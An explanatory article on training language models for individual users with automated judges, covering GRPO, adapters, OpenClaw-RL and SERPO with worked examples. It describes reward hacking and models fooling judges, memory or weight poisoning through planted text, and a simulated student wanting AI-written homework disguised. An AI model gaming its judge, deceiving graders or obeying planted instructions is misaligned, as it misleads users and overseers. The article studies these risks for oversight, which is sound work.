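# Optimizing AI models for individual users with automated judges, and how to oversee the result

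## How a model is optimized for one user by an automated judge

Per-user optimization means further training or tuning a released AI model on one user's prompts or conversations to suit that person better. Most of these models are large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Billions of stored numbers, called weights, determine how probable each next token is. A provider usually trains one set of weights and serves it to everyone. One method of per-user optimization is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and a training program changes the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable.

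In the older form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and a second model learns to predict their choices. Hiring a panel of raters for a single customer would be impractical, but an automated judge is cheap enough to rate thousands of outputs for one person, and it can be the only source of reward. Few published systems train a separate set of weights for each user with a purely automated reward. The closest match is *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a judge scores each turn of a personal agent from the user's next reply and the weights change while the agent is in use.

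### The loop

Suppose a user often asks for letters to clients. The provider collects these prompts, perhaps a few dozen. For each prompt, the model generates several outputs, called rollouts, which differ because the model chooses tokens partly at random. The judge gives each rollout a numerical score. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, then moves on to the next prompt. After some passes through the prompts, the provider deploys the updated model, the user writes new prompts, and the cycle can start again.

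OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers fitting a model to their own task, describes the same cycle. It recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, which one frequent user could supply. OpenAI has closed its reinforcement fine-tuning service to new users and is winding it down.

There are three kinds of judge. A reward model is a network that has learned from comparisons to output a single quality score. A language model can also act as a judge if it is instructed to give a grade. The third kind is a checker that applies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. These kinds overlap, since the checker is often itself a language model. OpenAI's worked example combines them. The model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. An exact text match on the verdict decides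 half the score, and a language model rates the explanation from 0 to 1 for the other half. A right verdict with a worthless explanation therefore earns 0.5, the same as a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation, which whoever chose the weights may not have noticed.

Each kind of judge has its own blind spots, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes to a loss of information. A reward model reduces many people's varied preferences to one number. A language model used as a grader has its own biases, and a checker that looks only at final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess. Personal taste makes judging harder. OpenAI advises developers to choose tasks on which qualified experts, working independently, would agree. Experts are unlikely to agree on whether a letter sounds the way one person likes unless someone first writes down that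 preference in enough detail for strangers to apply it.

### One update, worked through

Many experiments with automated judges use an update rule called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, introduced it to save memory. Proximal policy optimization, the standard method at the time, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the average score of the group of rollouts instead.

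Suppose the model writes four versions of a letter and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.16, 0, 0 and 0.16, which average 0.08, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.08, or 0.28. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

| Rollout | Score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
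| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1.41 |

The update makes the tokens of the first letter more probable and those of the last less probable. The two middle letters contribute nothing. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing any token's probability. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rather than four. If all four letters had received the same score, every advantage would be zero. This is why OpenAI warns that its method cannot help a model that always gets the lowest score or always gets the highest.

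Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the first letter scored 0.9 for clear wording but also opened with a compliment, the update reinforces the compliment too. Personalization drift, a change in the customized model's behavior beyond what its user asked for, can start this way even when the judge is not at fault.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between scores, which may be due to chance. Scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 produce exactly the advantages in the table. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division helped when scores were dense and noisy, raising the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1% on one set of creative-writing prompts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training models to recommend items, works out a worst case in which an item that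 one of 40 people named earns the same advantage as an item that all 40 named, though it also reports that dividing by the group's standard deviation helped one of its models. But a judge that compares several competent letters for one user will often give them similar scores, and GRPO will turn those small differences into full-sized advantages.

### Holding the model near its starting point

Training programs often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The program maximizes the judge's score minus a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute the divergence, the program samples outputs from the new model, takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each is under the new model than under the starting model, and averages the results. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

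Researchers disagree about how much protection the KL penalty provides. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large training runs omit it, and argues that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training toward regions where small changes in the weights have little effect and the reward model tends to be more accurate. KL divergence also measures only changes in probability, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while barely raising it, so a low value is weak evidence that a customized model still behaves like the original.

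Adapters make it practical to keep separate weights for each user. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, so that the model computes with W + γBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the thinnest possible pair holds 8,192. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that even such "rank 1" adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its explanation is that the score carries only about one bit of information per rollout, so the adapter has little to store.

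An adapter's low rank may itself limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters without a KL penalty and saw no loss of accuracy. Divergence from the starting model grew with the adapter's rank. Their models had 1 to 3 billion parameters and their runs were short, so the result is weak evidence about an adapter that keeps learning from one user for months.

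### Four arrangements

Training a private adapter is only one way to fit a model to a person, and the alternatives differ in what they leave behind.

| Arrangement | What lasts | What a person can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own weights for each user | The user's adapter, until someone deletes or retrains it | Only numbers |
| Shared weights trained on several users | The common weights, for all of those users | Only numbers |
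| A changed prompt or memory | The text, which goes before each new request | The text itself |
| A search for one output | Nothing in the model | The chosen output |

When users share a model's weights, what the judge rewards for one user can change the replies another user gets. Private adapters avoid that, but much of what they learn may not be specific to the user. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examined adapters trained separately for different users and identified 32 directions of change common to one group. These directions captured 54% to 68% of the "energy" (a measure of size) of the changes in other users' adapters, against 0.78% for random directions. The researchers then built a system with shared components and just eight numbers per user, compared with 4.19 million in each private adapter. Their system performed better on all 12 measures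 they report. The adapters were trained on records of past inputs and outputs, without a judge, so the proportions could differ under reinforcement learning. The small size helps an overseer less than it appears to, because the eight numbers mean nothing without the shared components that turn them into behavior.

Some systems combine these arrangements. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares a shared adapter with the user's examples in the prompt, an adapter trained for each user, and an adapter that another network generates for the user. None of these changes the base weights, so a provider can remove the customization by removing the adapter or the prompt examples.

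The usual form of search is best-of-n, in which the model generates n outputs, the judge scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The judge's mistakes still affect which output the user sees, but they have no effect beyond that output unless the model is trained on them, in which case they affect every later conversation.

### Reward hacking and the overoptimization curve

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score in ways that leave the intended quality unchanged or worse. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and noise. In these terms, hacking is the stretch of training in which the average bias term rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. For example, if a judge is biased toward self-praise, it will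 give a higher score to a letter that calls itself excellent. Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe the terms separately, and hacking often becomes visible only after training has gone wrong.

The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings cost too much for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. Its verdicts served to train smaller judges, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The authors then optimized language models against the small judges and watched what happened to the large one's score, which they treated as the true reward. For reinforcement learning the true reward followed the formula

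R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b depend on the judge.

With the invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.4, true reward is 1.00 at d = 1. The slope of the curve, a − b − b log d, is zero when log d = 1.5, so true reward peaks at about 1.79 near d = 4.5. It falls to 1.35 at d = 8 and to zero when log d = 2.5, near d = 12.2. At that point the model is no better than before training, and beyond it the model is worse. The small judge's score rises throughout, so a provider who watches only that score can't tell that the model has passed the peak.

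Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn mostly to outputs unlike any in the judge's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In their runs, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not increase true reward at a given KL distance, although they cautioned that this could depend on the settings. They also calculated that retraining the judge on fresh human data during optimization should raise the true-reward curve. When an automated judge is the only source of reward, there is no fresh human data to retrain it on.

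Later work has extended the curve and also weakened it as a guide. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons behind the judge. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6 and that of 300,000 is 12.6. By this rule a judge built on one user's 100 comparisons supports about 60% of the gain that 300,000 would, which is better than one might fear, but it also supports far less movement away from the starting model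 before the extra movement stops paying. (Gao and colleagues were gloomier about small samples. Below about 2,000 comparisons their judges did little better than chance.)

The 2022 experiments also did not cover manipulation of the judge that looks deliberate, because the models of the time were too weak for it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the reference score rose and then fell, as before, with some language-model judges. With others, the trained models kept scoring well by producing outputs that also fooled the stronger reference judge. A falling reference score is therefore good evidence of trouble, but a rising one may only mean that the model has learned to fool both judges.

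### What nobody has checked

A provider that tests its base model for safety has tested only W, but the user of an adapter talks to W + γBA, which may behave differently. Testing each variant separately is hard because there can be so many. *S-LoRA* (2023) served thousands of adapters from a single machine, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes companies that run thousands of specialized variants on one shared base model. If a test suite takes an hour, testing ten thousand variants takes ten thousand hours of machine time, and any adapter that keeps learning needs another hour of testing after each update.

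Reading the rewarded outputs is no easier. One of Thinking Machines' smaller runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, or 320,000 outputs. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, used 5.3 million. Training for one user could be much smaller. A hundred prompts with 16 rollouts each, repeated over ten passes, would produce 16,000 outputs. At a minute each, reading them would still take more than six weeks of full-time work for one customer, and training doesn't require the customer to see any of them. OpenAI's service automatically screens each training file before a job proceeds, but the outputs that the judge will reward don't exist yet.

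## A personal agent trained on its user's replies

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer, where it can read files and use tools. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang and colleagues train it on its user's replies, so the user doesn't have to rate its responses. An automated judge uses the user's reactions to help assess those responses. The user's corrections therefore limit the influence of the judge's own preferences, but only for faults that the user notices and mentions.

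### From a reply to a reward

The judge is a language model that receives the assistant's output and what came next, either the user's message or the result of a tool the assistant ran. It votes +1 if the task seems to have moved forward, −1 if the user wants something redone or changed, and 0 if the evidence is unclear. The system can collect several votes and use the majority as the reward.

Wang and colleagues print the judge's instructions in an appendix. The instructions count any request for a change as negative feedback, so a user who likes a letter but then asks for a shorter version to send as a text message would produce a −1. A tool result without an error counts as positive, so an assistant that deleted the wrong file would probably earn +1 if the deletion ran without an error, and the user's complaint would count against a later turn. The printed template also omits the user's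 original request, so the judge has to infer from the reply what the user had wanted.

A score doesn't show what the model should change, so the judge also looks for a correction in the user's reply. If it finds one, it writes a hint of one to three sentences. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" gets a score but no hint. The training program adds any hint to the original prompt and computes the probability the same model now gives each token. It then trains the model to behave without the hint more as it does with the hint, a technique called distillation.

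The combined loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = w₁ · L(score) + w₂ · L(hint)

with both weights set to 1. The first term is the clipped GRPO update, but without a group. A live user sees only one answer to each prompt, so there are no other rollouts to compare it with, and the reward itself becomes the advantage of every token in the answer. The second term works token by token. At each position in the answer, the program takes the four tokens that the model considered most probable and gives each token v the advantage

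A(v) = s(v) · clip(log q(v) − log p(v), −1, +1)

where p(v) is the token's probability without the hint, q(v) its probability with the hint, and s(v) its share of the four tokens' total probability under p. The clip replaces any difference beyond −1 or +1 with that limit, so that one extreme difference can't dominate the update.

### One exchange, from reply to update

Suppose a user asks the assistant to write to a plumber about a leak at 14 Elm Road. The assistant's letter opens with "Dear Mr. Ortiz" and gives the right day for a visit. The user replies, "Less stiff, and start with the address." The judge votes −1 and writes the hint "Start with the address and write informally." (It actually writes three hints, and the program keeps the one that changes the model's list of likely tokens least, because randomly chosen hints made training slower and less stable.) With invented probabilities,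 the hint has this effect on the first word of the letter:

| First word | Without hint | With hint | Log difference, clipped | Share | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dear | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| Hello | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 0.21 | −0.15 |
| Hi | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 0.50 | +1.00 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The update mostly teaches the model not to begin with "Dear". It also pushes the model to begin with the address, as the user explicitly asked, but this push is twelve times weaker because the model rarely begins that way. The −1 from the score applies to the whole letter, including the correct day of the visit.

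The program updates the weights once it has collected 16 samples, a far smaller batch than companies use when they train on live reactions. The loss doesn't confine the change to letters to plumbers, so the user's next letter to a lawyer may also be less formal. Wang and colleagues included a KL penalty when they first described the method in February 2026. Their later paper gives a KL coefficient for its general-purpose agents but not for its personal ones, so it is unclear whether anything besides clipping kept the personal models near their starting point.

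### Weights against stored memory

In the personal experiments, all the users were simulated. Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, played a student doing homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a teacher commenting on it. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family was both the assistant under training and the judge. Each session covered one school mathematics problem. The user's opening message was fixed and gave no hint of the user's preferences, so the assistant had to learn them in earlier sessions to give a good first answer. Wang and colleagues counted training as successful when the first answer satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions, and recorded how many sessions that took, averaged over five runs.

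They compared this with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store information from past conversations and add it to later prompts without changing the model's weights.

| Simulated user | Shared weights | Own weights | Mem0 | Cognee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| Average | 10.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

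(The memory columns are for each user separately. The shared-weights rows in fact average 10.4, but the paper prints 10.3.)

The paper's headline figure of about ten sessions comes from having all three users train one model. When each user had a separate model, weight training took an average of 15.0 sessions, and each memory system took 15.1. Over five runs, that difference is not an advantage. Results varied widely between users. Weight training was three to four sessions faster than memory for the teaching assistant and slightly faster for the teacher, but for the student it took almost six sessions longer than Mem0. With separate models, training on the judge's score alone averaged 21.1 sessions and training on hints alone averaged 29.4, so only the combination matched memory. Wang and colleagues point out that memory makes every later prompt longer, whereas new weights don't. That is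 a real advantage, though stored text is easier to read and correct.

Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing helped so much because the three users' goals support one another. But much of the gain may simply come from more frequent updates. The program updates after every 16 samples, whoever supplied them, so three simultaneous users produce roughly three times as many updates for each session a user completes. The three users also gave the model different jobs, which it could recognize from the opening message. Two people who wanted opposite styles for the same job would be a harder test of shared weights.

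An earlier version of the experiment scored how well the answers fitted the user. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw RL trains AI agents simply by talking*, the student's score rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight updates with the combined method, but only to 0.25 with the judge's score alone. Much of the useful information evidently came from what the user had written, and a system without user replies would lack it.

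### What counted as success

The student objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed final answers. The teaching assistant rejected any grading comment under 100 tokens. The teacher wanted friendly comments, which Wang and colleagues identified by phrases such as "well done!" or "excellent!"

These are surface markers, and a model can produce them without giving the person the qualities they stand for. A model can pad a comment past 100 tokens without making it more specific. One of the paper's "before" examples, the curt comment "Correct. Well done!", already contains a warm phrase. In another example, the untrained model wrote only "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it praised the pupil for converting three weeks to 21 days, called this "a key step many students miss", and added five emoji. The teacher had asked for friendliness and patience, but not for emoji or for a claim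 about other students that the model had no evidence for. One example is not enough to establish personalization drift, but counting warm phrases would not detect this change and might even give it a higher score.

The student's goal raises a different problem, because whoever grades the homework has an interest in knowing who wrote it. On the project's code page, Wang and colleagues describe a student who "does not want to be found using AI", and the paper likewise says the student tries to avoid appearing to rely on it. The judge considers only whether the answer fulfilled the user's intent, so a successful disguise gets +1. In the shared-weights runs, one model learned both to write homework that didn't look AI-written and to grade homework for the two people such homework might mislead. However, the student prompt printed in the appendix forbids the simulated student to ask the assistant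 to hide its help, and has the student ask for an explanation instead. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, and its test of success, the absence of AI-like formatting, is consistent with either version of the student.

### Side effects and safety

The paper and its appendices report no tests of the personal models' safety, or of any behavior besides the target preference. They don't report whether the mathematics was correct, although the problems came with an answer key. The student's figure of 19.2 sessions measures only how quickly the formatting disappeared, so the experiment can't show whether anything else changed.

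Wang and colleagues did track one unwanted change in a different experiment, which trained a model to use tools on mathematics problems. Answers kept getting longer during training. By the end, half of them hit the length limit, or a fifth when the program clipped the differences produced by the hints. The researchers also warn that misleading or malicious feedback could poison a model that learns online, and that a personal model's weights may contain private information, but they leave both problems to future work.

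The evidence on safety comes from training that was not for a single user. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness alone, and scored the two separately. After the helpfulness training, 84% of the safety gains remained. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a reward with no safety term need not erase earlier safety training. But a single phase of training for general helpfulness differs from months of updates toward one person's wishes, especially if those wishes include deceiving someone.

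### Learning from the reply without a judge

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do away with the judge altogether. They put the user's follow-up message itself into the prompt and compare the model's token probabilities with and without it. If x is the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's follow-up, the advantage of the i-th token is

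A(i) = log p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so the update discourages them. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities with and without it hardly differ, and the model learns almost nothing. OpenClaw-RL's hint term uses the same comparison, but the judge first condenses the user's reply. Leaving out the judge removes one source of error, though the result still depends on how the model interprets the reply.

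For a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries, the trained model beat its untrained version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. It did at least as well as a model that had the user's full profile in its prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B both wrote the user's replies and judged the comparisons, so these figures measure agreement with Qwen3-8B's simulation of the user. The reversal shows that the trained model can unlearn the style it was taught, but not whether any side effects would disappear too.

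Unlike Wang and colleagues, Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the general abilities of their models, which were trained on 14,000 conversations with many people. An 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly on every benchmark in the main comparison. A 4-billion-parameter model followed instructions better, but its score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. A provider that measures only the user's satisfaction could easily miss small losses like this. A model trained on one person's conversations would also see far less variety than these models did.

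The paper also warns that users' replies may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that someone could use repeated interaction to steer a model toward unsafe behavior. The method does not distinguish harmless from adversarial signals. A theoretical result in the paper adds to this concern by showing that, under idealized assumptions, the method implicitly maximizes the user's own hidden reward. If it works as intended, it therefore gives users whatever they respond well to. The paper suggests that the prompt containing the user's reply could also include principles for interpreting it, but does not present this as a tested safeguard.

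### Two meanings of "drift"

In research on personalization, "drift" usually means a change in the user's preferences, which a good system is supposed to follow. Personalization drift is instead an unrequested change in the model. The two can look alike from outside because the model starts to answer differently in both cases.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, study the user's kind of drift. They give each user an adapter and update it in successive periods on the user's own writing, without a judge. To choose the training texts, they calculate a drift score:

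S = −(log p_adapter − log p_base) + log p_base

The first part is high when the current adapter predicts a text worse than the base model does, and the second part screens out gibberish. Suppose the base model gives two texts an average log-probability of −2.0 per token, while the adapter gives one −2.5 and the other −1.2. The first text scores −1.5 and the second −2.8, so the first has priority. The adapter trains only on the top-scoring 30% of texts. A high score may mean that the user has changed, or that the adapter has moved away from how the user has always written. In the second case, the update would pull the adapter back because it trains on the user's real text, a reference that a judge's score doesn't provide.

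The tests used abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 shoppers, and scored the generated texts with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely their word sequences match what the person actually wrote. For abstracts, the adapter alone raised ROUGE-L from 0.147 to 0.155, and adding retrieval of the user's earlier texts raised it to 0.191. For reviews, the adapter alone left it at 0.125, and adding retrieval raised it to 0.143. As in OpenClaw-RL, changing the weights did less than one might expect once stored text was available. Kim and Kim also warn of "drift toward harmful objectives", meaning drift in the model, but their evaluation tests only how well the output fits the user.

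*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) produces private adapters without training separately for each user. It trains one shared network that reads a user's recent interactions and writes the adapter directly. The system keeps a record of the user that stays at 8.7 megabytes as the history grows, and revises it when new interactions arrive. An optional "surprise" threshold postpones the revision until the current adapter predicts the new data badly enough, although revising more often gave better results. Adapters for different users had an average cosine similarity of 0.572, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, compared with 0.998 for an earlier system of this type. These larger differences are good for personalization, but they also mean that a provider learns less about other users' adapters from testing one.

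One experiment in *WASP* comes close to measuring unwanted change. Xie and colleagues altered some of a simulated user's preferences for film genres, then tested the model on the genres that the update had not mentioned. The model was right about these 99.7% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a rival method, so an update can leave related preferences almost intact. The experiment covers only taste in films, and the paper's stated limitations don't mention safety.

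An attacker can also fake a change of preference. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tested assistants with stored memory on conversations in which some changes of mind were genuine and others came from text an attacker had planted, for example in a shared document. A memory that favored the latest statement accepted 85.7% of genuine changes, but 51.6% of attacks also succeeded. The paper's own system quarantines doubtful claims and asks the user when it is unsure. It accepted 83.5% of genuine changes, and attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time, or 24.7% when the attacker had studied the defense.

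Hossain and colleagues also prove a limit on defenses that consider only how long ago the old preference was last confirmed and which channel the new claim came through. Against a worst-case attacker, the rate at which such a rule accepts planted claims plus the rate at which it rejects genuine ones is at least 1 − δ. Here δ measures how different planted claims look from genuine ones on those two features, from 0 (the attacker imitates genuine changes perfectly) to 1 (the two never look alike). If δ is 0.2, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted claims must reject at least 70% of genuine ones.

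These experiments concern memory, but OpenClaw-RL may be open to the same attack. Its judge reads tool results as well as the user's messages, so an instruction planted in a web page could end up in a hint and then in the weights. An owner can look for a planted sentence in memory and delete it, but if the sentence has gone into a weight update along with 15 other samples, the owner would have to restore an earlier copy of the weights and lose whatever the model has legitimately learned since.

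## A model that writes its own rubric and grades itself

Many users never comment on an answer, which leaves a system like OpenClaw-RL with little to learn from. Test-time reinforcement learning doesn't need comments. It updates a model's weights on the same prompts the model has to answer, using rewards built from the model's own outputs. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the OpenClaw-RL researchers) extends this method to questions that have no single right answer. The model writes a rubric for each prompt, grades its own responses and trains on the grades, without labeled answers, human feedback or an outside judge.

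### Rewarding the majority

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the original version, works on problems with a short final answer. The model attempts each problem 64 times, and *TTRL* treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that reach that answer get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the model. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%.

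The gain is surprising because the majority vote was often wrong. Early in training it picked the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 7 three times and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 7, so the three attempts that gave 7 wrongly get a reward of 1 and the rest correctly get 0. That makes 70% of the rewards correct, but the update still makes the model more likely to answer 7.

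He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the KL penalty, fully optimizing against one vote raises p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 0.4, p rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds, though a real update covers only part of each step. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so training strengthens whatever the model already preferred. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward for confidence, only three answers changed from right to wrong or vice versa.

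Over a long training run on many problems, accuracy rises and then falls, as in the overoptimization curve. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the model ends up writing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. A bonus for rare answers can prevent this collapse, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that a fixed bonus works only if the program adds it before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

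He and colleagues found training stable with 128 problems or fewer, and reward hacking with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces the collapse to anything that pushes all answers the same way, such as a favorite format. In Ding's model, the critical number of problems is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ measures how strongly the shared push affects each answer. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. One user may supply only a few dozen prompts, but these probably resemble one another more than the problems in a mathematics collection do, so the safe number for that user could be well below 128. Ding tested the theory in simulations and on a small network, not on personal prompts.

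### When there is no answer to count

Voting requires answers that a program can match, but two good letters to a client will almost never match. Wang and colleagues tried two workarounds. One reduces each response to its main recommendation, in at most 15 words, and rewards the responses whose summaries fall in the largest cluster of similar ones. The other splits responses into separate claims and rewards each response for including claims that appear in at least half of the responses.

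Counting claims worked better, but it can't penalize an omission that most responses share. In the paper's example, a woman in her third trimester asks about persistent headaches, which can be a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. If most responses recommend rest and water and only a few recommend a same-day examination, counting claims rewards the more common advice.

### SERPO's loop

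SERPO starts with three copies of the deployed model. One writes responses and learns. The other two, a rubric writer and a judge, keep their starting weights. The program visits each prompt many times.

1. Before training, the rubric writer reads the prompt alone and drafts three to eight criteria, which describe either merits or faults.
2. The learning model writes eight responses. For each response and criterion, the judge explains its decision and ends with "true" or "false". The program takes the probabilities of these two words and computes q = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)). For a fault it uses 1 − q.
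3. The weighted average of these numbers gives each response a first score. The program picks the good, normal and bad responses whose scores G, N and B make (G − N)(N − B)(G − B) largest, and stores them in an archive covering three visits.
4. On every third visit, the rubric writer reads the archived responses and proposes up to five new criteria that separate the better ones from the worse.
5. Each criterion gets a usefulness d = 4 × variance × agreement. The variance is that of its scores across the archive. Agreement is the number of archived pairs it ranks in the expected order minus the number it reverses, divided by all pairs, or zero if that is negative. A criterion that stays in the bottom quarter three times running drops out.
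6. The program rescales each criterion so that archived bad responses average 0 and good ones average 1. The average weighted by d is the reward for a GRPO update.

The refresh is necessary because a criterion that every response satisfies no longer tells responses apart, as Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RARE*. In the headache example, once most responses advised contacting a clinician, the rubric shifted to specific warning signs such as disturbed vision.

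### Two criteria, four responses

Suppose the rubric for the headache question has one merit, "advises an examination the same day", and one fault, "gives false reassurance", weighted equally. To keep the example short, the model writes four responses and the archive is empty. The judge's probabilities are invented.

| Response | q, same-day examination | q, false reassurance | First score | Archive | Reward |
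| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Good | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 | | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Normal | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Bad | 0.00 |

Response 1 scores (0.90 + 1 − 0.10)/2 = 0.90. Responses 1, 3 and 4 enter the archive because the product of their gaps is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.031, compared with 0.15 × 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.026 if response 2 were the normal one. Both criteria rank the three archived responses in the right order, so each has an agreement of 1. But scores on the first criterion vary much more, so its usefulness is 0.43, compared with 0.03 for the second, and it gets 94% of the weight in the reward. After rescaling, response 2 gets 0.75 on the first criterion and 0.50 on the second, for a weighted total of 0.74.

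The weights depend on how well a criterion separates the current responses, not on how much it matters. False reassurance might do a patient more harm than a missing recommendation, but its weight here is 6%. If responses later differ on it, its weight will recover, unless the program has already deleted the criterion.

Step 5 is also circular. The existing rubric ranks the responses, and a new criterion gains weight by agreeing with that ranking. A criterion that reverses the ranking gets the minimum weight of 0.01, even if it is right. The loop can therefore refine its first rubric but has little ability to detect that the rubric was wrong. For example, if a user likes blunt letters, an early criterion that rewards courtesy could shape the rubric from then on.

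### Results on health and research questions

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B (about 4 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5-9B (about 9 billion). The prompts came from the official 500-question version of HealthBench, a set of health questions, and from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. After 30 training passes through the prompts, GPT-5.1 graded the models' new responses to the same prompts against each benchmark's official rubric. Its grades did not affect training. For comparison, they also trained each model with a larger outside judge, Qwen3.6-27B, that could see the official rubric.

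| Method | HealthBench, 4B | HealthBench, 9B | ResearchQA, 4B | ResearchQA, 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 32.30 | 44.68 | 57.29 | 68.62 |
| Vote on main advice | 34.27 | 53.75 | 57.91 | 67.43 |
| Vote on claims | 43.71 | 60.88 | 69.39 | 79.45 |
| SERPO | 49.83 | 65.31 | 77.60 | 83.18 |
| Outside judge, official rubric | 56.14 | 68.41 | 82.73 | 90.21 |

The 9B model had the largest gain on HealthBench, 20.63 points. The 4B model gained 17.53 points on HealthBench and 20.31 on ResearchQA. SERPO achieved between 67% and 87% of the improvement from training with an outside judge, although that judge used the same rubric as the final grader.

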